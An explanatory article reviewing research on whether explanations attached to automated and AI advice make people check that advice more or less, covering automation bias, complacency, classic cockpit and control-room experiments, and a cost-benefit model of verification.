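# Whether explanations of automated advice increase or decrease human checking of the advice

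## What counts as checking automated advice, and how it is measured

Automated advice is a recommendation, prediction or answer from a computer system that a person can accept or reject. Much of it now comes with reasons, because language models, the text-generating AI systems behind today's chatbots, usually justify their answers without being asked. Researchers disagree about whether those reasons help people examine the advice or persuade them that they do not need to.

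Suppose a woman with retirement savings asks an automated advice system whether she should change funds. It recommends moving her money from fund A to fund B. It explains that fund B charges 0.2% a year and fund A charges 0.9%, that both track the same share index, and that the lower fee should leave her with noticeably more money over twenty years. She then has to decide whether to open the two funds' fee schedules, which are one click away.

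The advice is the recommendation to move, and the explanation is the three sentences. An explanation is any set of reasons given in support of advice, whether or not they describe how the system reached it. A written explanation uses ordinary sentences. A feature-based explanation shows which inputs weighed most in a prediction, for instance as a heat map over an X-ray or a ranked list of factors beside a credit score. The fee schedules are the evidence, meaning the documents or data she can use to check the advice. Checking, or verification, means comparing the advice with something other than the system's output, such as a document or one's own calculation. Opening fund B's schedule and finding a charge for early withdrawal counts as checking, but rereading the three sentences does not.

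Reliance is acting on the advice, whether or not one has checked it. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. An override is a decision against the system's advice. Discrimination is the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, which is different from accepting more or less advice overall. A person who accepts every recommendation never underrelies but does not discriminate. Psychologists use two more terms for failures to check. Automation bias is using automated advice in place of one's own search, and complacency is monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

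### Arguments for an answer and reports of a process

The sentences about fees give reasons why the advice is right. They may not describe how the system arrived at it. The model may have produced "fund B" because that name appeared more often in its training text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where they use "explanation" to mean an account of why the answer is correct, without assuming anything about why the model gave it.

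Specialists call an explanation plausible if it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge language models' explanations of their own answers to be highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a model writes the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. Similarly, the step-by-step reasoning that many models display can set out a valid path to the solution without being the computation the model performed, according to *State over Tokens* (2025).

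Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so researchers test the faithfulness of its explanations indirectly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. In a common test, they delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this works well for language models, which may still label a review positive or negative after all the sentiment words are removed. They concede that an unchanged answer is itself a sign that the explanation was unfaithful.

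How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the person wants to know. The woman with the savings can check whether the fee is 0.2% against a fee schedule, however the model reached its answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) similarly argues that the best aids help users verify a recommendation and need not make the system fully transparent. But an auditor who suspects that a lender's model penalises certain postcodes needs a faithful report of how the model reached its decision, and a good argument for refusing the loan is no substitute. Herrewijnen and colleagues want decision-makers to evaluate a model's explanations as arguments, though they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

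An explanation can also contain the information needed to show that its answer is wrong. One question in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong answer, "yes", came with an explanation that put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of just under half. A reader could catch the error by dividing one figure by the other, but this tests only whether the explanation is consistent. If the model had given false population figures that matched its answer, the division would have seemed to confirm it.

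### From doubt to decision

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate the steps between reading advice and acting on it. Their review covers hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, from chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or citizens. They define scepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need verification. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources. It has two layers, attempting a check and detecting the error, because a person can do the first without the second. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision.

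Any of these can occur without the others. The woman may doubt the 0.2% figure but move her money anyway because she is in a hurry. She may try to check the figure in the fee schedule but read the wrong row and feel reassured. She may also reject the advice because she dislikes chatbots, without having found an error in it. If an experimenter recorded only where the money went, the first two cases would look the same as accepting the advice without hesitation, and the third would look the same as rejecting it after a careful check.

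Most experiments have measured whether people rely on advice, but not whether they check it. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies by the steps each one examined. All 18 are marked as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. The count of six may be too high, because the outcomes listed for one of those studies are self-reported reliance and the accuracy of answers. The typical study introduces a warning or a source link that should make people doubt or check the advice, then measures only their reliance at the end, so any doubting or checking has to be inferred.

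The inference can fail, as in one cited experiment where an intervention that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but particular AI-generated falsehoods kept their influence. The 18 studies are a selection, so the counts don't cover all research on decision aids. Most concern language models, but some test other kinds of advice, such as simulated AI advice on solving a maze.

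### Direct measures of checking

The most direct measure of checking is a record of what people opened. In a fact-checking task, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, placed two documents behind boxes on the screen and logged each time a participant opened one. They also asked participants which information they based their decisions on. The log shows that a participant began a check, but not whether they found the relevant line or understood it.

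Clicks on source links have the same weakness, and results from Kim and colleagues suggest how large it is. Of their 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the system's answer was wrong, people who clicked ended with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. So well over half of these attempted checks failed, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. Because participants chose whether to click, some of the gap may also come from existing differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

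People can inspect a source without clicking on it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and logged when they hovered the cursor over a reference as well as when they clicked. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample is tiny, and the researchers accept that cursor data may not capture attention fully. The data would miss, for example, a student who read a website's name and trusted it without moving the cursor over it.

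Browsing records show behaviour outside the laboratory. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who agreed to share them. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people followed a link inside an AI-generated summary 1% of the time in nearly 69,000 Google searches. These records cannot show whether the summary was right, or whether the searcher cared enough about the answer to make checking worthwhile.

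When advice is based on data that people can inspect, researchers can measure how much of the data they looked at. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants from an AI-supported dashboard, and recorded the pages they visited, their clicks and their time on each level of data. More intensive checking was associated with better choices. Kupfer and colleagues also note that people sometimes look up the necessary information and still follow wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) counts visits to AI sources separately from visits to other sources, which is useful because a second chatbot may repeat the first one's error.

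Follow-up questions are harder to interpret. A user who asks "Where does that fee come from?" may be starting a check, but if the reply gives no source, the user still has only the system's claims to rely on. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues had participants answer questions with ChatGPT and then repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. The other three went from wrong to right, and in two of those ChatGPT had switched to the right answer.

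Chat logs allow the same measure on a larger scale. The AI company Anthropic reports in its *AI fluency index* that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning, in conversations where the model produced a polished piece of work. The sample was 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration*. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* describes the data as correlational. Chat logs also don't record anything the user does in another window, where much checking happens.

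Asking people whether they check advice is easier than watching them do it. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted text on average, but the survey could not distinguish sensible selective review from complacency. People may also overstate how much they check. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) stressed that sources matter, but some admitted that clicking through to them felt like too much effort.

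### Indirect measures

Time on task is the least indirect of these measures. Kim and colleagues found that participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not. But participants may also take longer because they have a longer explanation to read or are distracted, and an expert may complete a real check in seconds.

Agreement and accuracy measure checking less directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected for objectively measuring whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and eight underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight how often they switched to it. Agreement and switching rates alone don't show whether the advice was right, and accuracy doesn't show how people reached their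 decisions.

Agreement has a further defect, which is that people often agree with advice because they already thought the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance in such cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only disagreements. They define the level of reliance as

γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

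where a is the final decision, y^AI the system's recommendation and y^H the person's own judgement beforehand. Suppose a reviewer's first judgement differs from the advice in 20 cases out of 100, and she gives way in 10 of them. She agrees with the system 90% of the time, but her reliance is 50%.

The formula requires a first judgement, and in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This procedure makes people think about the problem first, which many chatbot users never do.

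### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Accuracy can conceal an increase in how often people accept wrong advice. In an invented example, a reviewer must accept or reject 100 automated recommendations. Her decision is correct when she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

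| Wrong recommendations out of 100 | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations | Errors caught without explanations | Errors caught with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 78 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| 70 | 56 | 48 | 35 | 21 |

With 20 wrong recommendations, explanations raise her correct decisions from 66 to 78 but reduce the number of errors she catches from 10 to 6. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report a success. The explanations raise her acceptance rate by 20 percentage points for both right and wrong advice, so the change in correct decisions is 0.2 times the number of right recommendations minus 0.2 times the number of wrong ones. Her accuracy therefore rises if most of the advice is right, stays the same if half of it is, and falls if most of it is wrong.

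None of these figures measures whether she opened a file, so higher accuracy does not show more checking. Someone who checked nothing in either condition could make the 12 extra correct decisions because she found the advice more convincing when it came with reasons.

Whether her ability to tell right advice from wrong has improved can depend on the measure used. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice is 20 points in both conditions, which suggests no improvement. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of such judgements, converts each rate to a position on a normal curve before subtracting, and on that scale her sensitivity rises from about 0.52 to about 0.76.

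Researchers also disagree about when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests, including whether people accept advice more often than it is right, and whether they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. When 20 of the recommendations are wrong, the system is 80% accurate. Explanations raise the reviewer's overall acceptance from 66% to 86%, so her reliance becomes excessive by the first test. It is not excessive by the second, because she still accepts right advice much more often than wrong advice.

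People can follow a system as often as it is right and still follow it in the wrong cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a system that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only right ones. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall from the best attainable result into a loss from following the system too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases.

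Both losses are measured in payoffs because some errors cost more than others. In the first row of the table, explanations lead the reviewer to accept 16 more right recommendations and 4 more wrong ones. Her accuracy goes up, but she is worse off if accepting a bad recommendation costs more than four times as much as rejecting a good one, which could easily be the case with loans.

Experimenters usually choose what share of the advice is wrong. Kim and colleagues made half of their system's answers wrong, and in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) the share was 30%. The latter study found no significant difference in overall accuracy between groups given different supporting information, then compared their accuracy on only the questions the system answered wrongly. Unlike overall accuracy, this measure does not shift with the share of wrong answers.

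## How people stop checking automation that usually works

Psychologists studied people who failed to check machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on process control, pointed out that engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but leave a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. People are bad at this job. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators who rarely do a task by hand also lose the skill they need to take it over.

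She also argued that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check its decisions by repeating the work. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Complacency in monitoring

Aviation investigators called crews "complacent" when they assumed all was well and stopped checking. At first, the main evidence of complacency was the accident itself, so the term explained little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) first showed the effect in an experiment, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*.

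In two experiments, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine dealt with a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

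When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so the gauges were not too hard to read. People with other work had shifted their attention to that work, and they had little reason to shift it back when the automation behaved the same way all session.

### Omission and commission errors

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation that tells people what to do, rather than automation that people monitor. They described a problem they called automation bias, which can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a client overlooks an early withdrawal charge that an adviser system failed to mention. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite contrary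 information, as when a client buys a fund that the system recommends as cheaper although the fee schedule shows that it is more expensive.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared the same task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, each a little over eight minutes long. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

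The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, which students could have caught with one look at the gauges or map. They followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Yet the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 out of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so the new errors were not visible in overall accuracy.

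The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Commission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, with a correlation of around 0.6. Apparently, people can know that a system makes mistakes and still rely on the system to catch them.

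Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some learned that they could verify the instructions, some learned that they had to, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Neither a second crew member nor the prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training and 3.31 for those told that they must verify. None of the training reduced omission errors. The finding about crews calls for some caution because the experimenters also gave the second student multiplication problems. A parallel simulator study at NASA found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional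 pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

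Complacency and automation bias overlap because anyone who follows advice without checking it shows both. A person who reads the contrary data but decides that the machine is more likely to be right shows only automation bias, because they checked and then weighed the result wrongly. In an influential 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both arise largely from where people direct their attention. They reported both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's training cut commission errors by about a third, which is compatible with their conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

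Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise two later reviews that changed the emphasis again. Goddard and colleagues (2012) put most weight on a person's general readiness to trust automation. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and gave more weight to how hard the automation is to verify. This qualifies the 1993 result, because a laborious check, like competing tasks, can use up a person's attention.

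### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experimenters were calling people complacent without saying how much checking would have been enough. Someone with several things to watch should look most often where something is most likely to need attention. A system that almost never fails needs only an occasional look, so some failures will be missed. If a warning appears on a gauge for ten seconds at an unpredictable moment, an operator who glances at the gauge every 40 seconds will catch one warning in four on average. If 40 seconds is the best interval given her other duties, her misses are bad luck rather than complacency.

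On this view, an experimenter has to compare how often people check with the optimal rate of checking. Moray called people complacent if they look less often than the optimum, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look at the optimal rate. The optimum depends on how often the system makes errors, how much time and effort a check takes, and how much harm a missed error does.

This is a good objection to the early monitoring experiments, which counted missed failures, but it is less persuasive against Skitka's commission errors. Her students could already see the false instruction, and a glance at an instrument they knew was accurate would have exposed it. If they had looked less because they were sensibly attending to other work, they should have kept the marker on target better than students without the aid, but Skitka found no significant difference.

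Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, a research group in Berlin, responded to Moray's challenge in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by recording what people looked at. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a response. Students had to click on tank levels, gas flows and other readings to see them, so the log recorded which ones each student opened. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings were relevant to checking each diagnosis.

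While the aid's diagnoses were correct, students opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. The aid then gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. During the earlier faults, the students who followed it had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught it.

This benchmark still falls short of what Moray asked for, because it describes a complete check but not how often one is worth making. Determining that would require weighing the effort of each click against the harm of each wrong repair. However, the researchers had warned all the students to cross-check the aid, so a low score does show that students checked less than they were asked to.

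### Three routes to a commission error

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a newer version of the same simulation to find out what people did just before they accepted a false diagnosis. They trained 56 engineering students for several hours to find faults by hand. One group of 14 then kept working by hand. Of the other three groups, one had an aid that named the fault, one had an aid that also listed the actions to take, and one had an aid that carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

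The automated aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks, then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the false diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, one misdiagnosed the same fault.

In an earlier study of aircraft icing by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), wrong information from an aid left pilots worse off than having no aid, and the damage was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as describing the situation. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in commission errors. However, the students whose aid did everything accepted its diagnoses more quickly and skipped more of the laborious steps when a fault was hard to verify. Their results also gave some support to Bainbridge's worry about lost skill. When the aids were withdrawn, these students controlled the system by hand slightly worse than they had at the start, while the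 other two groups had improved. They could still diagnose faults, which they had continued to practise.

The logs showed that only seven of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis had skipped any of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, including those that contradicted the aid. They might have noticed the contradiction and sided with the aid, or never noticed it.

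The time they spent on each reading suggested the second possibility. While the aid was right, students who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

To test this directly, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, who all used the aid that carried out repairs once they confirmed. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that only students who had passed a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding could take part. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the false diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and what those readings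 had shown. Eleven students had accepted the false diagnosis, and their answers showed that they had done so in three different ways.

| Route to the error | Readings opened | What the student could report | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cross-checking | Some of those needed | Not enough to expose the error | 6 |
| Discounting contrary data | All of those needed | The readings that contradicted the aid | 1 |
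| Looking without taking in | All of those needed | Wrong or missing readings | 4 |

In incomplete cross-checking, the student starts to verify the diagnosis but stops before checking a reading that would confirm or refute it. This is complacency in its original sense. In the first experiment, students' checks were less complete when checking took more effort. While the aid was right, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

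In discounting, the student opens all the data, understands that they contradict the aid, and follows the aid anyway. This is a bias in the strict sense, because the student has both the data and the aid's advice and gives the advice too much weight. Only one student did this, and he could not give a clear reason.

Four students looked at the readings without taking them in. They made all the right clicks, but the evidence against the false diagnosis had no effect on them. Three reported that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

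Faulty memory may explain part of this. A student could have read the low figure, accepted the diagnosis and then misremembered the figure as one that fitted it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions sometimes recalled confirming cues that had never been there. But faulty memory does not easily explain the unchanged reading times in the first experiment, because the log recorded them before anyone asked a question. Together, the two experiments make inattention the better explanation for most of these cases, although four people are too few to show how common it is.

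A measure of checking based on clicks gives the same perfect score to someone who opens all the necessary data and absorbs none of it as to someone who reads it carefully. In the first experiment, the share of necessary readings that students opened did not differ significantly between those who caught the false diagnosis and those who followed it. A website's records would show that the woman with the retirement savings had checked fund B's fee schedule even if she looked at the 0.9% charge without taking it in and still believed it was 0.2%.

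Eye-tracking has the same weakness. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at their autopilot's mode display and still acted as though the autopilot were in a different mode. Reading time is a better measure, but it separated careful from careless students only when the aid was wrong. An organisation could not tell from staff logs covering months of correct advice who would notice an error. It would have to plant some errors, or ask people what they had just read.

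### How success and failure change checking

Manzey and colleagues expected two opposing processes to affect how much people check an automated aid. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises trust, so people check less. Because the aid is nearly always right, checking less usually has no bad consequences, and they cut back further. In the second, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more. The researchers expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a correct diagnosis.

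The second experiment tested this by varying what students saw before the final false diagnosis. Half the students saw one false diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final false one and others saw 20.

Trust changed much as the researchers had predicted. It rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen only correct diagnoses. A single early failure cut it sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the loss. Checking did not decline significantly over the session in either group, but students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The early failure therefore continued to affect checking after stated trust had largely recovered.

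Earlier experience of failure also made students less likely to follow the final false diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had met a failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Six students followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and five did so after 20.

So the experiment supports the idea that failure makes people check more, but only weakly supports the idea that checking gradually declines. The first experiment offers some evidence of a decline, because students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. Manzey and colleagues regard that as efficient, since the students kept opening the ones they needed. They also point out that a laboratory experiment has to compress into a few hours a process that takes months or years at work.

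Trainers could deliberately expose people to a failure, which may make them more careful, but an experiment by Bahner and colleagues shows that this helps only partly. During training, half the students experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the other half were only told that such failures were possible. In the main session, the aid gave nine correct alarms before missing a fault for the first time. Of the students who had only been told about such failures, 80% also missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, because experiencing a real failure had made the students who had only been warned more careful.

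The same training did not improve how the students handled false diagnoses. Both groups opened about as many of the relevant readings and were about equally likely to follow the wrong advice. The researchers had found the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment, where students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to learn that a particular function can fail, not that the whole aid needs watching. The analysis included only 23 students, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but a trainer who relies on staged failures would probably have to stage one of each important kind.

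Experience also fails to protect some people. Two of the students who had already noticed the aid's error, or at least seen it fail, still followed its second false diagnosis. Skitka's students who had learned about automation bias still followed more than 40% of the false instructions. Caution can also go too far. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which people whose first encounters with a system showed its weaknesses made fewer errors but went on to underestimate what it could do.

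### How far the findings carry over to AI

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias in work with AI, published between 2015 and 2025 and covering 19,774 participants. About a third concerned healthcare. Wrong advice from AI often made decisions much worse. In one mammography study, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Thirty doctors interpreting heart traces showed a similar pattern.

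These figures establish overreliance but do not show which of the three routes the doctors took. Agreement with wrong recommendations, the most common measure of automation bias in the review, does not distinguish between them. The difference matters because a radiologist who examined the scan and persuaded herself that the AI was right needs different help from one who barely looked.

Some older findings recur in studies that measured checking. In a hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues logged how closely people inspected an AI dashboard. People checked more after learning that the system could make errors, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti take this as a reason to make verification easier instead of relying on accountability, although students in Skitka's later accountability experiment did respond when they were held accountable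 for accuracy.

Trust may also spread further with AI than it did in the control-room simulation, where Bahner and colleagues' students distrusted only the function that had failed. In one of the reviewed studies, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that people tend to carry trust from one AI system over to another, which they do not usually do with human colleagues. If so, a long run of good answers from one chatbot could make people less likely to check a different, less reliable one.

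Three studies in the review found no automation bias in its usual form. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to decide, with an algorithm's help, whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, so they were following advice selectively, when it fitted a stereotype. Studies of police officers and mental health professionals also found that people accepted advice that matched their own judgement and resisted advice that did not.

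Romeo and Conti reply that people may express reluctance and still follow wrong advice, as radiologists did in another experiment. That is a fair point about what people say, but it does not rebut the finding that they choose which advice to follow. Which view is right affects which errors people will miss. If people defer to automation generally, any wrong recommendation is dangerous. If they mainly look for confirmation, the dangerous recommendations are the wrong ones that match what they already believed, because nothing prompts them to check.

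The review gives little direct evidence about language models. Its 35 experiments mostly tested diagnostic aids, alerts and predictions, and none of the systems is listed as a chatbot. It also excluded preprints and conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

Checking a chatbot's advice is probably harder than checking diagnoses was in the control room. The Berlin students had spent hours learning to find faults by hand, and knew which two to four readings would confirm or refute most diagnoses. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension often does not know which document would confirm or refute the answer, or that such a document exists.

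## When checking is worth the effort, and how an explanation changes that

On Moray's view, the right amount of checking depends on a system's error rate, the effort a check takes and the harm of a missed error. An explanation can change some of these factors, or a person's beliefs about them.

### A model of the decision to check

The following model is a simplified illustration, not a description of how anyone thinks. A person believes the advice is wrong with probability q, and would lose L by following wrong advice. A check costs c in time and effort. If the advice is wrong, the check exposes the error with probability d. On average the check saves q × d × L, so the person gains from checking when

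q × d × L > c

Suppose the woman with the retirement savings thinks there is a 10% chance that moving to fund B is a mistake, and that the mistake would cost her £2,000. Working through both funds' documents would reveal the mistake 60% of the time, and she considers the effort equivalent to losing £80. The table shows how an explanation that changes these figures would affect her decision.

| Situation | q | d | c | Value of the check | Worth making? |
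|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.6 | £80 | £120 | Yes |
| Explanation halves q | 0.05 | 0.6 | £80 | £60 | No |
| Explanation halves q and cuts c | 0.05 | 0.6 | £30 | £60 | Yes |
| Explanation halves q and raises d | 0.05 | 0.9 | £80 | £90 | Yes |

An explanation lowers c if it tells her which page of the fee schedule to open. It raises d if it tells her what to look for. For example, if she has read that fund B charges 0.2%, she will recognise 0.9% as a contradiction. Both changes favour checking, but an explanation that makes the advice seem more likely to be right lowers q, which discourages checking.

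Her belief q can be wrong. If the explanation halved q by giving her good evidence, she is right to skip the £80 check. But if the true chance of a mistake is still 10%, she gives up a check worth £120 to save £80. This can easily happen, since people may find advice more convincing just because it comes with reasons.

Experience changes q too. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a formal model of people working with AI assistants, assumes that people check an assistant when they doubt it and avoid mental effort when they can. In this model, a person's estimate of the assistant's accuracy is

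(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where ρ₀ is the accuracy they have heard it has, κ is the weight they give that figure, and m is the number of right answers they have seen in n cases. Suppose the woman has heard that her system is 90% accurate and gives this as much weight as ten cases of her own. After five right recommendations her estimate is 14/15. Her q has fallen to 6.7%, and without an explanation the check is now worth exactly the £80 it costs. One more success makes it a waste of effort. If checking is her only way of finding out whether the advice was right, she will then stop learning about the system, even if it gets worse. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and Manzey and colleagues saw only weak signs of such a gradual decline in their control-room simulation.

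### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed the cost-benefit account of explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers blamed fixed biases in human thinking, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the tasks were the cause. In one task, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation gave an estimate for each ingredient. Checking those estimates takes about as much effort as judging the whole meal, so the explanation saves no work.

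The five experiments had 731 online participants in all. Participants had to pick the real exit from four options in each maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Whenever it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that passed through a wall, so checking the path would reveal the mistake.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Half of the 340 participants saw only the recommended exit, and the other half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes but made no detectable difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. A small maze is easy to check without help. In a large maze, a person without the highlighting has to solve the maze to check the exit, whereas a person with it only has to follow the path and make sure it doesn't cross a wall.

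In the second experiment, another 170 people saw the path written beside the maze as directions, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighting, in both medium and large mazes, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions described the same path as the highlighting, including where it went through a wall. But to find the wall, a reader had to trace each word on the maze and then return to the right place in the list, which may be no easier than solving the maze.

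This result is little evidence about the fluent explanations that language models write. A list of directions contains no argument, and it apparently did not make the advice more persuasive, since people with the list overrelied no more than people without it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then tried to make errors impossible to miss. For one group of only 15 people, the rest of the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted no wrong answers. The design is hard to copy outside a laboratory, because a system that could detect its own illegal step would not need to recommend it.

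The fourth experiment paid its 114 participants one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they overrelied less when the pay was higher. In the fifth, 76 people could solve a maze with only the recommendation for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to measure how much each person valued the explanation. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. In the medium maze, 19 credits came to about two cents.

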